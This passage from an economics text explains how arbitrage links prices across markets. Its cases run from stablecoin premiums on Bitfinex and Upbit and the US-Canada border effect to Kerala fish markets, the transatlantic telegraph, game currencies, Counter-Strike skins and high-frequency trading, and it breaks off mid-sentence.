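
USDC holders had to wait to redeem, but they were redeeming for dollars, whose value did not depend on how many people redeemed. TerraUSD could be redeemed immediately for Luna, and because these redemptions pushed down Luna's price, more arbitrageurs would have made TerraUSD collapse faster.

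### A dollar on Bitfinex

Redemption can also fail on a single exchange while it works everywhere else. A customer who sells bitcoin for dollars on an exchange receives a balance, which is the exchange's promise to pay them those dollars. If withdrawals are slow or uncertain, that balance may be worth less than the same sum in a bank.

In April 2017 the American bank Wells Fargo stopped processing dollar transfers connected to the exchange Bitfinex. *Bitcoin arbitrage* (Flowerday, Gandal and colleagues, 2026) compared bitcoin's dollar price on Bitfinex with its price on Coinbase, Kraken and Bitstamp from January 2017 to June 2021. To rule out momentary differences, it counted a gap only when the lowest price on one exchange during an hour was above the highest price on another in the same hour. When there was a gap, bitcoin was usually more expensive on Bitfinex.

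Leaving Bitfinex out of the comparison removed 80.5% of the hours with a price gap, while leaving out any other single exchange removed between 5.8% and 10.4%. Without Bitfinex, gaps lasted 3.6 minutes on average instead of 11.1.

Suppose bitcoin costs 10,000 dollars on Coinbase and 10,300 on Bitfinex. A trader who buys a bitcoin on Coinbase and sells it on Bitfinex ends up with 10,300 dollars in a Bitfinex account. If withdrawing them is so difficult that traders value a Bitfinex dollar at 97.1 cents, that balance is worth about 10,000 dollars and the trade makes no profit. This is the same calculation as the shadow exchange rate for the won, except that both balances here are called dollars.

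Flowerday and colleagues accept that bitcoin may have been overpriced on Bitfinex as well, and prices alone cannot separate the two explanations. Thin trading is an unlikely cause, because Bitfinex had the highest volume of the four exchanges until late 2018 and the second-lowest volatility. The gaps also widened around the Wells Fargo cutoff, the banking problems of October 2018, and legal action by New York's attorney general. They often disappeared when Bitfinex was excluded from the data. But the measure ignores fees and transfer delays, so not every gap was a profitable trading opportunity.

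Stablecoins can come loose on one exchange too, as the dollar token USDe did on Binance in October 2025.

### JPYC on Upbit

JPYC is a Japanese stablecoin pegged to the yen. Holders can exchange it one for one with yen, and bank deposits and government bonds back it, according to FinWave Japan's *JPYC、横浜銀行グループの横浜キャピタルから3億円の新株予約権付融資で資金調達* (2026). A yen cost about 8.8 won on 17 September 2026, when the Korean exchange Upbit listed JPYC. The coin reached 37.6 won that day, 4.3 times the price of a yen, Financial News reported.

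Nothing had happened to the issuer or its reserves. Few coins were available on Upbit, and a crowd of buyers competed for them. Upbit later gave its trading data to a member of parliament, and 박 (2026), in *엔화보다 비싸게 산 ‘엔화 코인’⋯2만명 몰리고 평가손실 50억원*, lists what people paid between 17 and 21 September:

| Premium over the yen | Buyers | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 100% | 5,542 | 26.9 billion won |
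| 100% to 200% | 13,728 | 105.9 billion won |
| 200% to 300% | 11,449 | 85.4 billion won |
| 300% or more | 2,574 | 8.3 billion won |

Some people bought in more than one of these ranges. In all, 21,219 people paid at least 10% too much. They spent 259.9 billion won on 12.76 billion coins, an average of 20.4 won each, or about 2.3 times what a yen cost.

At the peak, a trader could in principle have minted a million JPYC for a million yen, worth 8.8 million won, and sold them on Upbit for 37.6 million won. The trade required access to the issuer in Japan, an account at Upbit, and a way to turn the won back into yen. Firms that supply coins to exchanges around the world could easily have obtained JPYC from the issuer, but they were kept off Upbit by the same limits on foreigners and companies that 이데일리 blames for the premium on dollar stablecoins. Korean individuals could trade on Upbit, but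 capital controls limited how much money they could send abroad to buy JPYC.

The barrier slowed arbitrage but did not stop it. By 27 September the price had returned to about the value of a yen, which Financial News attributes to newly issued coins and more arbitrage. On 21 September, 3,792 people who had bought early and kept their coins were down by an average of 1.33 million won, about 5 billion won in total. Another 7,006 buyers had sold at an average profit of 454,000 won. Upbit's data left out the losses of people who had already sold, so buyers' total losses are unknown.

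Critics asked whether Upbit had properly checked how many coins were available before the listing. On 22 September the Korean news agency Newspim reported that the parliamentary committee responsible for finance was considering whether to summon the heads of the main exchanges over distorted stablecoin prices and other matters.

The same thing happened two months later, in November. Radar Digital's *USDS hits 480% premium on Upbit after deposit block* reports that USDS, a dollar stablecoin, reached 7,835 won after Korean exchanges suspended deposits of it. Traders who held USDS elsewhere could not deliver it to buyers paying nearly six times its value.

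### The right to redeem in law

Since 30 June 2024, the European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has given every holder of a stablecoin tied to a single official currency the right to redeem it from the issuer at any time and at face value. Redemption is normally free, but an issuer in trouble can charge fees, limit daily redemptions or suspend them under its legally required recovery plan.

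The United States adopted the GENIUS Act in July 2025, and it takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. The Act requires issuers to back their coins one for one with dollars or other low-risk assets, as Columbia Business School's *Can Stablecoins Stay Stable* explains. Issuers must also publish procedures for "timely redemption" and disclose their fees, which they can change only with seven days' notice. Only regulators may impose discretionary limits on timely redemption.

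The implementing rules have to define "timely". In February 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed a limit of two business days. If customers asked to redeem more than 10% of a coin's supply within 24 hours, the issuer would have seven calendar days.

Ma and colleagues' model implies that opening redemption to everyone, as the EU does, brings prices closer to par but raises the risk of runs unless reserves are liquid enough. Redemption fees have the opposite effects, and according to Chicago Booth's *How to Make Cryptocurrencies More Stable*, the model suggests that even moderate fees could reduce the risk of runs considerably. MiCA's recovery fees and the longer American deadline both slow redemption only when many people want it at once. The model also implies that letting issuers pay holders a return would help by making holders less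 eager to sell, but both laws forbid issuers from paying interest.

These rights protect holders against a discount but do much less to limit a premium, because a buyer who paid 37.6 won for a JPYC could redeem it for only one yen. To bring that price down, someone had to mint new coins and deliver them to Upbit.

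## Prices of ordinary goods across borders

JPYC's price fell back to about one yen in ten days because new coins could reach the Korean exchange electronically. A merchant trading cotton across borders has to transport, insure and store it, and the price at the destination may fall before it arrives. But the merchant can complete the trade by delivering and selling the cotton, without having to wait for other investors to change their minds, as the funds that bet on Royal Dutch and Shell did.

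### The width of the US-Canadian border

Engel and Rogers (1996), in *How Wide Is the Border?*, measured how much a national border adds to the price differences that distance produces anyway. They used consumer price indices for 14 categories of spending in nine Canadian and 14 American cities, from the late 1970s to the early or mid-1990s. For each category and each pair of cities, they calculated how much the relative price varied from one two-month period to the next. If arbitrage ties two cities closely together, this volatility should be small. They then estimated

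volatility = constant + β₁ × ln(distance) + β₂ × border + adjustments for each city and category

where "border" is 1 for two cities in different countries and 0 otherwise. Relative prices varied more between distant cities, and much more between cities in different countries than between equally distant cities in the same one.

The distance equivalent of the border is exp(β₂ ÷ β₁). Gorodnichenko and Tesar (2005), in *A Re-Examination of the Border Effect*, used the same data and estimated β₁ at 1.076 and β₂ at 12.026. These estimates give a distance of 71,438, which they report in kilometres. Engel and Rogers' figure was 75,000 miles, about three times around the equator.

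Because the equation uses the logarithm of distance, each doubling of the distance adds the same amount to volatility, about 0.75 on this scale. The border adds as much volatility as 16 doublings. If β₂ were 10% smaller, the distance equivalent would drop from about 71,000 to 23,000. This figure is a multiplier, since the same regression with distances in miles would give the same number, 71,438, in miles. Taken literally, two cities 100 kilometres apart on opposite sides of the border are as loosely linked as two cities 7 million kilometres apart in one country. In the working-paper version, Engel and Rogers (1995) gave 2,500 miles as their most conservative measure.

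The averages behind the regression are much less dramatic:

| City pairs | Typical variation in relative prices over two months |
|---|---|
| Both in Canada | 1.6% |
| Both in the United States | 3.1% |
| One in each country | 3.7% |

### Which country is the benchmark?

Relative prices varied about twice as much between American cities as between Canadian ones. Engel and Rogers' equation in effect compares cross-border pairs of cities with the midpoint of the two countries' figures, 2.35%. On that basis, leaving distance aside, crossing the border seems to add 1.35 percentage points of variation. It adds only 0.6 points compared with American pairs alone, and 2.1 points compared with Canadian pairs.

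When Gorodnichenko and Tesar let Canadian city pairs differ from American ones, β₂ fell to 4.148 and the border's distance equivalent fell from 71,438 kilometres to 47. In the published version, *Border Effect or Country Effect?* (2009), they attribute Engel and Rogers' border effect entirely to the difference between the two countries' price distributions.

The 47 kilometres is also a multiplier. Seattle and Vancouver are roughly 200 kilometres apart, so the estimate implies that they are as loosely linked as two American cities 9,400 kilometres apart. That border effect is not negligible. Gorodnichenko and Tesar also chose to report the smaller of the two possible effects, the one measured against American pairs, and they acknowledge that economic theory does not determine which benchmark is right. Their criticism discredits the 75,000-mile estimate but does not establish the true size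 of the border effect.

### Half-lives

Volatility does not reveal how quickly a price gap closes. For that, economists use the half-life, the time a gap takes to shrink by half. If a gap shrinks by a share s each year,

half-life = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − s)

If a price gap shrinks by 15% a year, its half-life is 4.3 years. A 20% gap falls to 17% after one year, 14.5% after two and 10.4% after four.

Economists have found roughly the same speed for real exchange rates, which compare two countries' general price levels in one currency. *What Remains of Purchasing Power Parity?* (Rogoff, 1995) described an emerging consensus that deviations from parity fade by about 15% a year. *A Panel Project on Purchasing Power Parity* (Frankel and Rose) found the same rate in 45 years of data from 150 countries. Rogoff's 1996 survey put the consensus half-life at three to five years, which means that deviations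 shrink by about 13% to 21% a year.

Rogoff found this puzzling. Real exchange rates vary so much in the short run that monetary and financial shocks seem the most likely cause. But the effects of such shocks should fade as shops reset prices and employers reset wages, which ought to take a year or two.

The consensus may be weaker than it sounds. *Quantifying the Halflife of Deviations from PPP* reports very limited support for a half-life of three to five years after accounting for uncertainty in the estimates. Rabe and Waddle estimate that the half-life averaged around three years between 1960 and 2015 and fell by 1.5 to 3 years over that period.

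Part of the slowness might come from averaging. Suppose the price gap for one good shrinks by 50% a year and the gap for another by 10%. The average rate is 30%, a half-life of 1.9 years. But gaps in the second good last longer and accumulate, so they dominate the data. If shocks to the two goods are independent and equally large, a researcher who assumes both gaps shrink at the same rate will estimate about 18% a year, a half-life of 3.5 years.

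Jean Imbs and three colleagues argued in *PPP Strikes Back* (2005) that this bias explains much of Rogoff's puzzle. Yu-chin Chen and Charles Engel replied that the bias is much smaller. They added that temporary errors in price data make gaps appear to close faster than they do, since an error that disappears the next month looks like a gap that arbitrage has closed. After correcting for these errors and for the small samples, they found that the puzzle remained. Both sides accept that prices of different goods converge at different speeds, so a half-life for a whole economy is a poor guide to any single product.

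### Fast outside the band, absent inside it

A single half-life also assumes that gaps of every size shrink at the same rate. In Obstfeld and Taylor's model, only the part of a gap outside the no-trade band shrinks, so one half-life fitted to both large and small gaps does not describe either accurately. If the band is 5% and half of the excess over that disappears each month, a gap of 30% halves in under two months, while a gap of 8% never falls to 4%.

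Obstfeld and Taylor fitted their model to prices since 1980 and found that price gaps outside the band could have half-lives of months instead of years. The estimated bands were about as wide as one would expect from ordinary transport costs, and wider where exchange rates were more volatile. On this account, arbitrage in goods works reasonably fast when it is profitable, and much of its apparent slowness comes from gaps too small to be worth closing.

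### Price tags and currencies

The United States and Canada use different currencies. If the Canadian dollar rises 10% against the US dollar and shops in both countries keep their prices unchanged, goods in Canada immediately become 10% more expensive relative to goods in the United States. Engel and Rogers thought such sticky prices explained part of the border effect, but probably not most of it.

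Gorodnichenko and Tesar give the exchange rate a larger role. In their estimates, price gaps took an average of 20 months to halve between American cities, 23 months between Canadian cities and 34 months across the border. After they removed the influence of exchange-rate movements, the cross-border figure fell to 23 months.

*Estimating the Border Effect* offers a better comparison, using prices and wholesale costs from one large grocery chain with stores in both countries. The median product's price differed by as much as 21% between adjacent stores on opposite sides of the border, but there was almost no such jump between neighbouring areas within a country. The gap at the border moved almost one for one with the exchange rate. This comparison avoids the dispute over benchmarks, although it covers only one chain.

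A fixed exchange rate is not enough to remove these gaps. *Currency Unions, Product Introductions, and the Real Exchange Rate* (Cavallo, Neiman and Rigobon, 2012) uses online prices for tens of thousands of identical products that four global retailers sold in dozens of countries. A product often had exactly the same price in different countries within a currency union such as the euro area, but prices differed widely between other countries, even when their exchange rate was pegged.

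Arbitrage probably doesn't explain that pattern. Denmark has pegged its krone to the euro, and carrying a lamp from Germany to Denmark is no harder than carrying it to Austria. Retailers probably choose one price for all the countries that share a currency, where customers can easily compare prices, and set prices separately elsewhere. Equal prices can therefore result from a company's pricing policy, without any trader moving goods.

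### The shop inside the price

Consumer prices also include local costs, such as rent and wages, that can't be shipped across borders. Suppose a jacket costs 40 dollars at the port in two cities. Rent, wages and local transport add 60 dollars in one city and 90 in the other, so the shops charge 100 and 130 dollars. The retail gap is 30% even though arbitrage has equalised the price at the port. If the port price rises by 10%, or 4 dollars, the shop price rises by 4% in the first city and about 3% in the second.

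An importer can't profit from the 30% gap, because importing more jackets doesn't reduce what shops pay their assistants. A customer could buy the jacket in the cheaper city, but few people will travel far to save 30 dollars. Rogoff lists the Balassa-Samuelson effect as a related reason for lasting price differences between countries. Where factories are very productive, wages rise throughout the economy, even in shops and restaurants that are no more productive than those elsewhere, so local services become expensive.

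This helps explain why consumer price indices converge slowly, since they include restaurant meals and medical care as well as shoes. It fits the grocery chain less well, because almost all the variation in the gap between its retail prices in the two countries came from differences in what it paid suppliers, not in its own markups. Those wholesale prices may include some local costs, such as warehouse workers' wages, but suppliers may also have charged different prices in the two countries.

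### Mobile phones in Kerala

Beach markets for fresh sardines avoid most of these complications. *The Digital Provide* (Jensen, 2007) uses a weekly survey of 300 fishing units in the Indian state of Kerala from September 1996 to May 2001. Boats could usually visit only one market a day, and fishermen at sea could not find out prices. Before mobile phones arrived, they all sold their catch in their local market.

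On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara's beach market found no buyers and dumped their fish. In two markets within 15 kilometres, sardines cost 9.8 and 9.9 rupees a kilogram, and 27 buyers were about to leave with nothing. Fuel for 15 kilometres cost about 205 rupees, which for an average catch of 381 kilograms could explain a price gap of only 0.54 rupees a kilogram.

Phone companies then extended their networks along the coast in three stages, and the signal reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea. Fishermen began to call buyers in several markets before choosing where to land. The table compares each region's five markets in the periods just before and just after the region got service.

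| Phone service began | Gap between highest and lowest price (rupees per kg) | Standard deviation of prices, as a share of the average | Boats unable to sell their catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | 7.60 → 1.86 | 68% → 14% | 8% → 0% |
| July 1998 | 7.30 → 1.79 | 55% → 12% | 4% → 0% |
| May 2000 | 7.60 → 2.56 | 54% → 14% | 6% → 0% |

Before phones, 50% to 60% of market pairs had price gaps larger than the cost of transport. Afterwards, almost none did. About a third of the boats now sold outside their local market on a given day, and that was enough to bring the prices together. Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average, while consumers paid 4% less.

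The remaining price gaps are about what one would expect from fuel costs. The five markets surveyed in Kozhikode district lie along 48 kilometres of coast. At the January 1997 rate, fuel to travel that distance would cost about 1.7 rupees per kilogram of an average catch.

Critics have since challenged Jensen's methods, and the Oxford Internet Institute asks how representative the findings are, but the timing is strong evidence in Jensen's favour. Prices converged in each region within weeks of the phones arriving, while they stayed far apart in regions still waiting for service. A general improvement in roads, boats or incomes could explain this pattern only if it had reached each of the three regions at the same time as the phones.

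### The transatlantic telegraph

Sardines spoil within a day, so a boat that chose the wrong market lost its catch. Cotton merchants could store their goods until prices improved, so fast news might have been less valuable to them. Steinwender (2018) tested this in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, using daily cotton prices in New York and Liverpool for the year before and the year after the transatlantic telegraph opened on 28 July 1866. Both exchanges graded cotton the same way, so the prices are for the same quality.

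Before the transatlantic telegraph cable, steamships usually took 7 to 15 days to carry news across the Atlantic. LSE Business Review's *The trade impact of the transatlantic telegraph* (2018) describes one such delay. On 30 September, demand from cotton mills pushed up the price of cotton in Liverpool. The New York market did not react until 9 October, when a ship brought the news and merchants rushed to buy cotton for export.

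| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of the latest news, in working days | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| New York price, pence per pound | 15.55 | 11.51 |
| Liverpool price, pence per pound | 18.11 | 13.16 |
| Average price gap, pence per pound | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Average daily exports to Liverpool, bales | 460 | 632 |

The average gap fell by 35% in pence, but only from about 16% to 14% of the New York price, because cotton had become cheaper. Steinwender works mainly in pence because 83% of merchants' transport costs depended on the cotton's weight rather than its value. The gap also became much steadier, with its variance falling by 93%, and by a similar proportion when Steinwender adjusted for the lower prices.

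The American Civil War had ended only three months before the data begin, so cotton markets might have been settling down anyway. But Steinwender also found that, within each of the two years, the price gap varied more when news was older, whether because bad weather had slowed the steamships or because the cable had broken. Merchants also could not have predicted when the cable would work, because laying a working one took five attempts over almost ten years.

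The cotton still crossed the ocean by ship, but merchants in New York had to guess less about the price it would fetch on arrival in Liverpool. Steinwender estimates the benefit at 8% of the value of American cotton exports, and compares the fall in price gaps to removing a tariff of about 7%.

News could not link the prices when merchants had no reason to ship. In May 1866, the threat of war between Austria and Prussia depressed demand in Liverpool so much that exporting cotton lost money. Merchants stopped shipping for about four weeks, and the price gap moved freely inside the no-trade band. Leaving out those weeks reduces the estimated fall in variance by about a third.

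## Game currencies sold for real money

Players of an online game earn its currency by killing monsters or mining ore, and spend it on weapons and other equipment. They can sell it for real money only if the company running the game allows it or fails to stop them, whereas cotton merchants could ship whenever the price gap covered the freight. The company can also change the supply of anything in the game at will.

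| Design | Examples | Official way to buy in with money | Official way to cash out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden exchange | World of Warcraft before 2015, RuneScape before 2013 | No | No |
| One-way exchange | WoW Token, EVE Online's PLEX, RuneScape bonds | Yes | No |
| Two-way exchange | Second Life, Diablo III from 2012 to 2014 | Yes | Yes |
| Tradable items | Counter-Strike 2 | Yes | No, but outside sites pay cash |

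### Gold that nobody was allowed to sell

World of Warcraft players sold gold, the game's currency, for real money, even though Blizzard, the company behind the game, prohibited it. A buyer paid on a website, then collected the gold from the seller's character in the game. Scientific American's *Gaming for Profits*, by the development researcher Richard Heeks, gives a retail price of about 10 dollars for 1,000 gold. Heeks estimates that more than 400,000 people, most of them in China, worked as "gold farmers", who play to produce currency for sale.

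Gold farmers earned about 50 cents an hour. If w is the hourly wage and g the gold a worker makes in an hour, a farm covers its wage bill only when the price of gold is at least

w ÷ g

At 10 dollars per 1,000 gold, each worker had to make 50 gold an hour, not counting the farm's computers or a broker's cut. Labour links the markets here, because an hour of it is cheap in a Chinese city and worth more once a player has turned it into gold. If farming pays much better than other work, more people start farming and the price of gold drops. Heeks reports that game currencies lost 85% of their dollar value between 2005 and 2009, and attributes this to the number of entrepreneurs who had entered the business. Some of the fall may also have come from characters getting stronger, which can let them make more gold per hour.

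When wages collapsed in Venezuela, some people turned to selling game gold. According to the American Foreign Policy Council, a million gold in RuneScape was worth about a dollar, and an hour of killing green dragons usually brought in at least 500,000 gold, or about 50 cents. Reason's *Venezuelan Victims of Socialism Are Using RuneScape To Make Money* (2026) quotes a player whose salary had dropped below 4 dollars a month, or about 2.5 cents an hour for a 160-hour month. He made hundreds of dollars a month from farming gold, so he must have worked extremely long hours or found something more profitable than green dragons. Caracas Chronicles' *The Gold Game* (2017) described the work as one of the stranger arbitrage opportunities of the crisis. These accounts are good evidence that low wages drew sellers in, but they don't show how much the new sellers lowered the price of gold.

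Game companies banned accounts, blocked Chinese internet addresses and delayed transfers between characters so they could investigate. When eBay stopped sales of game currency in 2007, hundreds of specialist brokers replaced it. That year Jagex, which runs RuneScape, redesigned the game to make selling gold much harder. Trade shrank but continued, and many players complained that the restrictions had spoiled the game. Jagex restored free trading in 2011. Gold farming in China still has what Zheng (2026) calls a mature industrial structure.

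A game's currency can be easier to trade for real money than to move within the game. World of Warcraft runs on many servers, each a separate copy of the game world, and in 2013 players could not send gold from one server to another, or directly between the two opposing sides on the same server. Kim (2015), in *The Predecessors of Bitcoin and Their Implications*, collected gold prices for both sides of six servers from a South Korean trading site. The 12 kinds of gold had different prices in won, even though anyone with won could buy any of them on the same site.

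Kim also found that prices were about 4% lower for each additional fresh listing, a sign of professional sellers. When the won was weaker, the price in won was higher, as expected for a game currency that foreigners also use. But the estimate implies that a 1% weekly fall in the won accompanied a gold price about 6% higher, far more than the exchange rate alone could justify. Because the data cover only five months, the direction of this relationship is more credible than its size.

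### Money in, but not out

Several companies later began to compete with the illegal sellers. Blizzard introduced the WoW Token in 2015. One player buys a token from Blizzard for 20 dollars and sells it in the game for gold. The player who buys it with gold uses it for 30 days of play, which normally cost 15 dollars. PLEX in the space game EVE Online and bonds in RuneScape work similarly. Selling gold directly for money remained against the rules.

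When the $20 token went on sale in America, it sold for 30,000 gold. Players could therefore buy gold safely for about 67 cents per 1,000. They had no reason to pay an illegal seller more, so the token capped the black-market price.

The WoW Token set only a weak lower limit on the dollar price of gold. A player could spend 30,000 gold on a token instead of paying $15 for a month's subscription, so gold was worth up to 50 cents per 1,000 to anyone who would otherwise have paid cash to play. But people want only so much playing time. A gold farmer with 10 million gold could buy 333 tokens, enough for more than 27 years, but Blizzard would not exchange them for cash.

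The ceiling also moves, because Blizzard fixes the token's price at 20 dollars but lets its price in gold vary. If players produce so much gold that a token costs 60,000 gold, the official price of 1,000 gold falls to 33 cents. If a new expansion makes players want gold quickly, more of them buy tokens to sell, so the token gets cheaper in gold and gold costs more dollars. Blizzard resembles a stablecoin issuer that mints at a fixed price but never redeems, so the token cannot cost much more than 20 dollars.

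Official sales did not eliminate the black market in EVE Online. *Virtual World Currency Value Fluctuation Prediction System Based on User Sentiment Analysis* used dollar prices for EVE's currency, ISK, from a tool that tracked many cash-trading services between July 2014 and January 2015, when players could already buy PLEX officially. An illegal seller has to undercut the official rate by enough to compensate buyers for the risk of fraud or a ban.

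Conditions outside the game also affect how people trade in EVE. Belaza, Ryckebusch and colleagues (2020), in *On the connection between real-world circumstances and online player behaviour*, compared players from 106 countries and found that those from countries with higher unemployment traded more efficiently and cautiously. Trading behaviour was also related to exchange rates. The study compared national averages, so it can't establish whether players were trying to save on a 15-dollar subscription or already had these habits outside the game.

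A disturbance inside EVE spread less easily to outside markets. Scientific American's *What Can Virtual-World Economists Tell Us about Real-World Economies?* describes a new asteroid belt with far too much zydrine, a normally rare mineral. The price of zydrine fell by half over six months. The developers then reduced how much zydrine players could refine from other compounds, and players stockpiled it until the price levelled out. Nobody outside EVE needs zydrine, so it had no independent outside price that the glut could affect.

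### A managed exchange rate in Second Life

Second Life is a virtual world where residents sell each other clothes, buildings and land. Before its operator, Linden Lab, opened a currency exchange, residents were trading more than US$300,000 worth of Second Life's currency a month on other sites, according to the company's statement in Finextra's *Linden Lab launches virtual currency exchange*. In CNNMoney's *How real money works in Second Life* (2006), Linden Lab's finance chief, John Zdanowski, said the company brought this trade together in one place to reduce volatility.

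The Linden dollar officially floats, but Zdanowski managed its supply to keep the rate against the US dollar steady. If strong demand pushes the price up, Linden Lab can create more Linden dollars and sell them. A falling price is harder to stop, because the company has to create fewer Linden dollars or take some out of circulation. It has not promised to buy them back. MIT Technology Review (2007) quotes terms of service under which the currency "is not redeemable for monetary value from Linden Lab". Residents who sell Linden dollars get their US dollars from other residents who buy them.

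Entropia Universe, another virtual world where players can cash out, fixed its currency at 10 units to the US dollar. The operator therefore can't let the currency depreciate when the game pays out too much of it, and has to control the payouts instead. An employee called the "balancing manager" spent six years adjusting them.

To cash out of Second Life, a resident sells Linden dollars on the exchange and then withdraws the proceeds, which Linden Lab holds as credit on the resident's account. Withdrawing carries a charge, but any credit left in the account automatically goes toward subscriptions and land fees. If a shopkeeper earns 250,000 Linden dollars at 250 to the US dollar, and the charges for selling and withdrawing total 8%, the shopkeeper receives 920 US dollars instead of 1,000. A resident who uses the credit for land fees avoids the withdrawal charge, so the wedge depends on how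 people use the money.

Linden Lab's *Faster Credit Processing & Upcoming Changes to Fees* describes legal compliance and the prevention of fraud and money laundering as part of the work of running the exchange. Even with fees, residents cashed out 60 million US dollars in a single year, according to Linden Lab's *Updates to LindeX and Credit Processing Fees*.

### Why Blizzard closed its auction house

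Blizzard released the fantasy game Diablo III in May 2012 with an auction house where players could buy and sell equipment for real money. Kim describes the auction house as a response to existing cash trading. Between November 2012 and November 2013, the dollar price of Diablo III gold fell by 93%. The price of World of Warcraft gold, which players were still forbidden to sell for real money, rose by about half in the last five months of that period.

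The legal exchange probably did not cause the collapse. Kim notes that currencies in new games usually lose value quickly, because players compete hardest at the start and the amount of currency grows to accommodate newcomers. But the exchange did not prevent the collapse either, because it let players sell gold for dollars without limiting how much gold they could make.

Blizzard announced in September 2013 that it would shut the auction house the following March. It explained that easy trading had undermined the point of Diablo, which is to kill monsters to find better equipment. A player who can buy a good sword for 2 dollars has little reason to spend the evening hunting for one. Blizzard did not give the falling price of gold as a reason. It also closed the separate auction house that used only game gold at the same time, so cash was not its only objection.

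### Counter-Strike skins

Players of the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 trade "skins", which change how weapons, knives and gloves look but give no advantage in play. Valve, which makes the game, also runs the online games store Steam. *CSTrader* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of market for skins. On Steam's own market, sellers pay a fee of about 15% and receive credit that they can spend only on Steam. On outside sites, sellers receive cash and often pay much lower fees. The Chinese site BUFF, for example, charges 1% to 3%.

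If a skin costs 100 dollars on Steam and an outside site charges a 2% fee, buying the skin on Steam and selling it there for cash is profitable only when the outside price is above about 102 dollars. When the outside price is below 85 dollars, someone who already plans to spend money on Steam can gain by buying the skin outside and selling it on Steam for 85 dollars of credit. This second trade does little to raise a low outside price, because only people who want Steam credit will make it, and Valve makes them wait seven days before they can resell the skin.

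Valve can change the width of this band. On 24 November 2026 it began letting game developers set their own percentage fee on Steam's market and cap the fee per sale, according to 2game.info's *Steamマーケットで出品中の値段を変えられるように 監視リストも追加* (2026). A cap would matter most for expensive items. For example, a 10-dollar cap would reduce a 5% fee on a 1,000-dollar knife from 50 dollars to 10, or 1% of the price.

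### Five red skins for a knife

Knives and gloves were the rarest items in Counter-Strike 2. On 22 October 2025, Valve began letting players exchange five skins of the next rarity down, called Covert, for one knife or pair of gloves. OP.GG's *Counter-Strike 2 Update* (2025) reproduces the release notes.

Hypebeast's *$2 Billion USD Wiped From ‘Counter-Strike 2’ Market Due to Game Update* (2025) gives two prices from before and after:

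| Item | A week before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pistol skin (Wasteland Rebel) | About $12 | Over $85 |
| Flip Knife | Just under $600 | About $275 |

At the old prices, five pistol skins cost 60 dollars, a tenth of the price of the Flip Knife. Once players could turn Covert skins into knives, they bought the skins, and the supply of knives was bound to grow. At the new prices, five pistol skins cost 425 dollars, more than the Flip Knife. The higher price may still be reasonable, because the exchange gives the player a random item from the same collection as one of the five skins, and some knives are worth far more than others. The cost of five skins should approach the average value of the possible items.

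The total loss is less certain:

| Source | Period | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| D'Anastasio | Overnight | 25%, or $1.75 billion |
| Hypebeast | From a week before the update to just after | From just over $6 billion to just under $4 billion |
| Tom's Hardware | Overnight | $3 billion out of $6 billion |
| Shi and colleagues | 25 September to 15 November | 15.6%, on a broad index |

The first row is the most careful account. D'Anastasio (2025), in *Market for 'Counter-Strike' Items Falls $1.75 Billion Overnight*, used data from the tracking company Pricempire. Her figures imply that the items had been worth 7 billion dollars, while Hypebeast, using the same company's data, puts the record high at just over 6 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Ludicrous $6 billion Counter Strike 2 skins market crashes* has the largest estimate. All the dollar figures value every skin at the going price, including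 millions that nobody was trying to sell, so they overstate how much money people could have made by selling before the fall. The smaller fall in Shi and colleagues' index covers a longer period, which includes part of the recovery.

Valve's decision clearly caused the crash. Prices plunged after the update came out at 7 p.m. in New York, and Covert skins and knives moved in opposite directions, as expected under the new exchange rule. Most trading took place outside Valve's own market. A 20-year-old trader in London told D'Anastasio he had lost $270,000 of a million-dollar collection in under a day. The Young Reporter's *First-person shooter game leaves young Chinese players with heavy losses* found that prices rebounded in November but stayed below what most buyers had paid.

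This shock could reach outside markets without arbitrageurs, because a skin sold for cash on a Chinese website is still an entry in Valve's database, and Valve had just made it possible to create more skins. The outside prices that fell were for in-game items, and none of these accounts reports an effect on the price of anything that exists independently of the game.

Skins lost 44% to 49% of their value between October 2025 and late November 2026, falling by 3.9 to 4.6 billion dollars from a peak of 8.7 to 10.4 billion, according to *CS2 item market cap falls by almost half in a year* (Wise, 2026). These estimates start from a higher value than the press reported at the time, so the dollar amounts can't be compared with those in the table. The later decline has too many possible causes to blame on one update. Valve released 22 new glove designs in March and let players use more kinds of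 cheap skins in exchanges from May. The average number of people playing at once fell from 1 million in February to 800,000 in October, and several outside trading sites closed. New York's attorney general sued Valve in February, claiming that the boxes in which players find rare skins illegally promote gambling (Associated Press, *New York sues Counter-Strike game developer saying 'loot boxes' promote gambling*, 2026).

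## Arbitrage bots and the speed of price convergence

Someone who buys a Counter-Strike skin on an outside site has to wait seven days to resell it on Steam. On large stock and cryptocurrency exchanges, programs make comparable trades in thousandths or millionths of a second. Price gaps close much faster because of these bots, but it is less clear how much the bots have narrowed them, or who keeps the profit.

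### Chicago futures and New York funds

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) compared the price of an S&P 500 futures contract that trades in Chicago with the price of a fund that tracks the same index and trades in New York. The two prices move almost perfectly together over an hour or a minute, but they hardly move together over a millisecond (a thousandth of a second) because news of a price change in one city has not yet reached the other. A trader who is quick enough can buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

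The median duration of arbitrage opportunities between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the matching exchange-traded fund in New York fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011. The median profit stayed at roughly 0.08 index points, or about 4 dollars per futures contract. Competition between bots shortened the opportunities without making them less profitable, because the profit depends on how far the index jumps before anyone can react. A faster bot only changes who collects it. Budish and colleagues estimate that arbitrage between these two markets was worth about 75 million dollars a year. One company spent around 300 million dollars on a straighter cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13.

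### What a race costs other traders

Suppose a share is worth $100.00 and a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, offers to sell it at $100.02. News then raises its value to $100.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel the old offer, while bots known as snipers send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival. Even if the market maker is as fast as each sniper, an order from one of the many snipers will usually arrive before the cancellation.

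Market makers recover these losses by charging everyone else more. In a simplified version of Budish and colleagues' model, the price jumps by J after each piece of news, k ordinary investors trade between jumps, and the market maker earns h from each of them. If N equally fast firms race, one as the market maker and the rest as snipers, their expected gains per jump are

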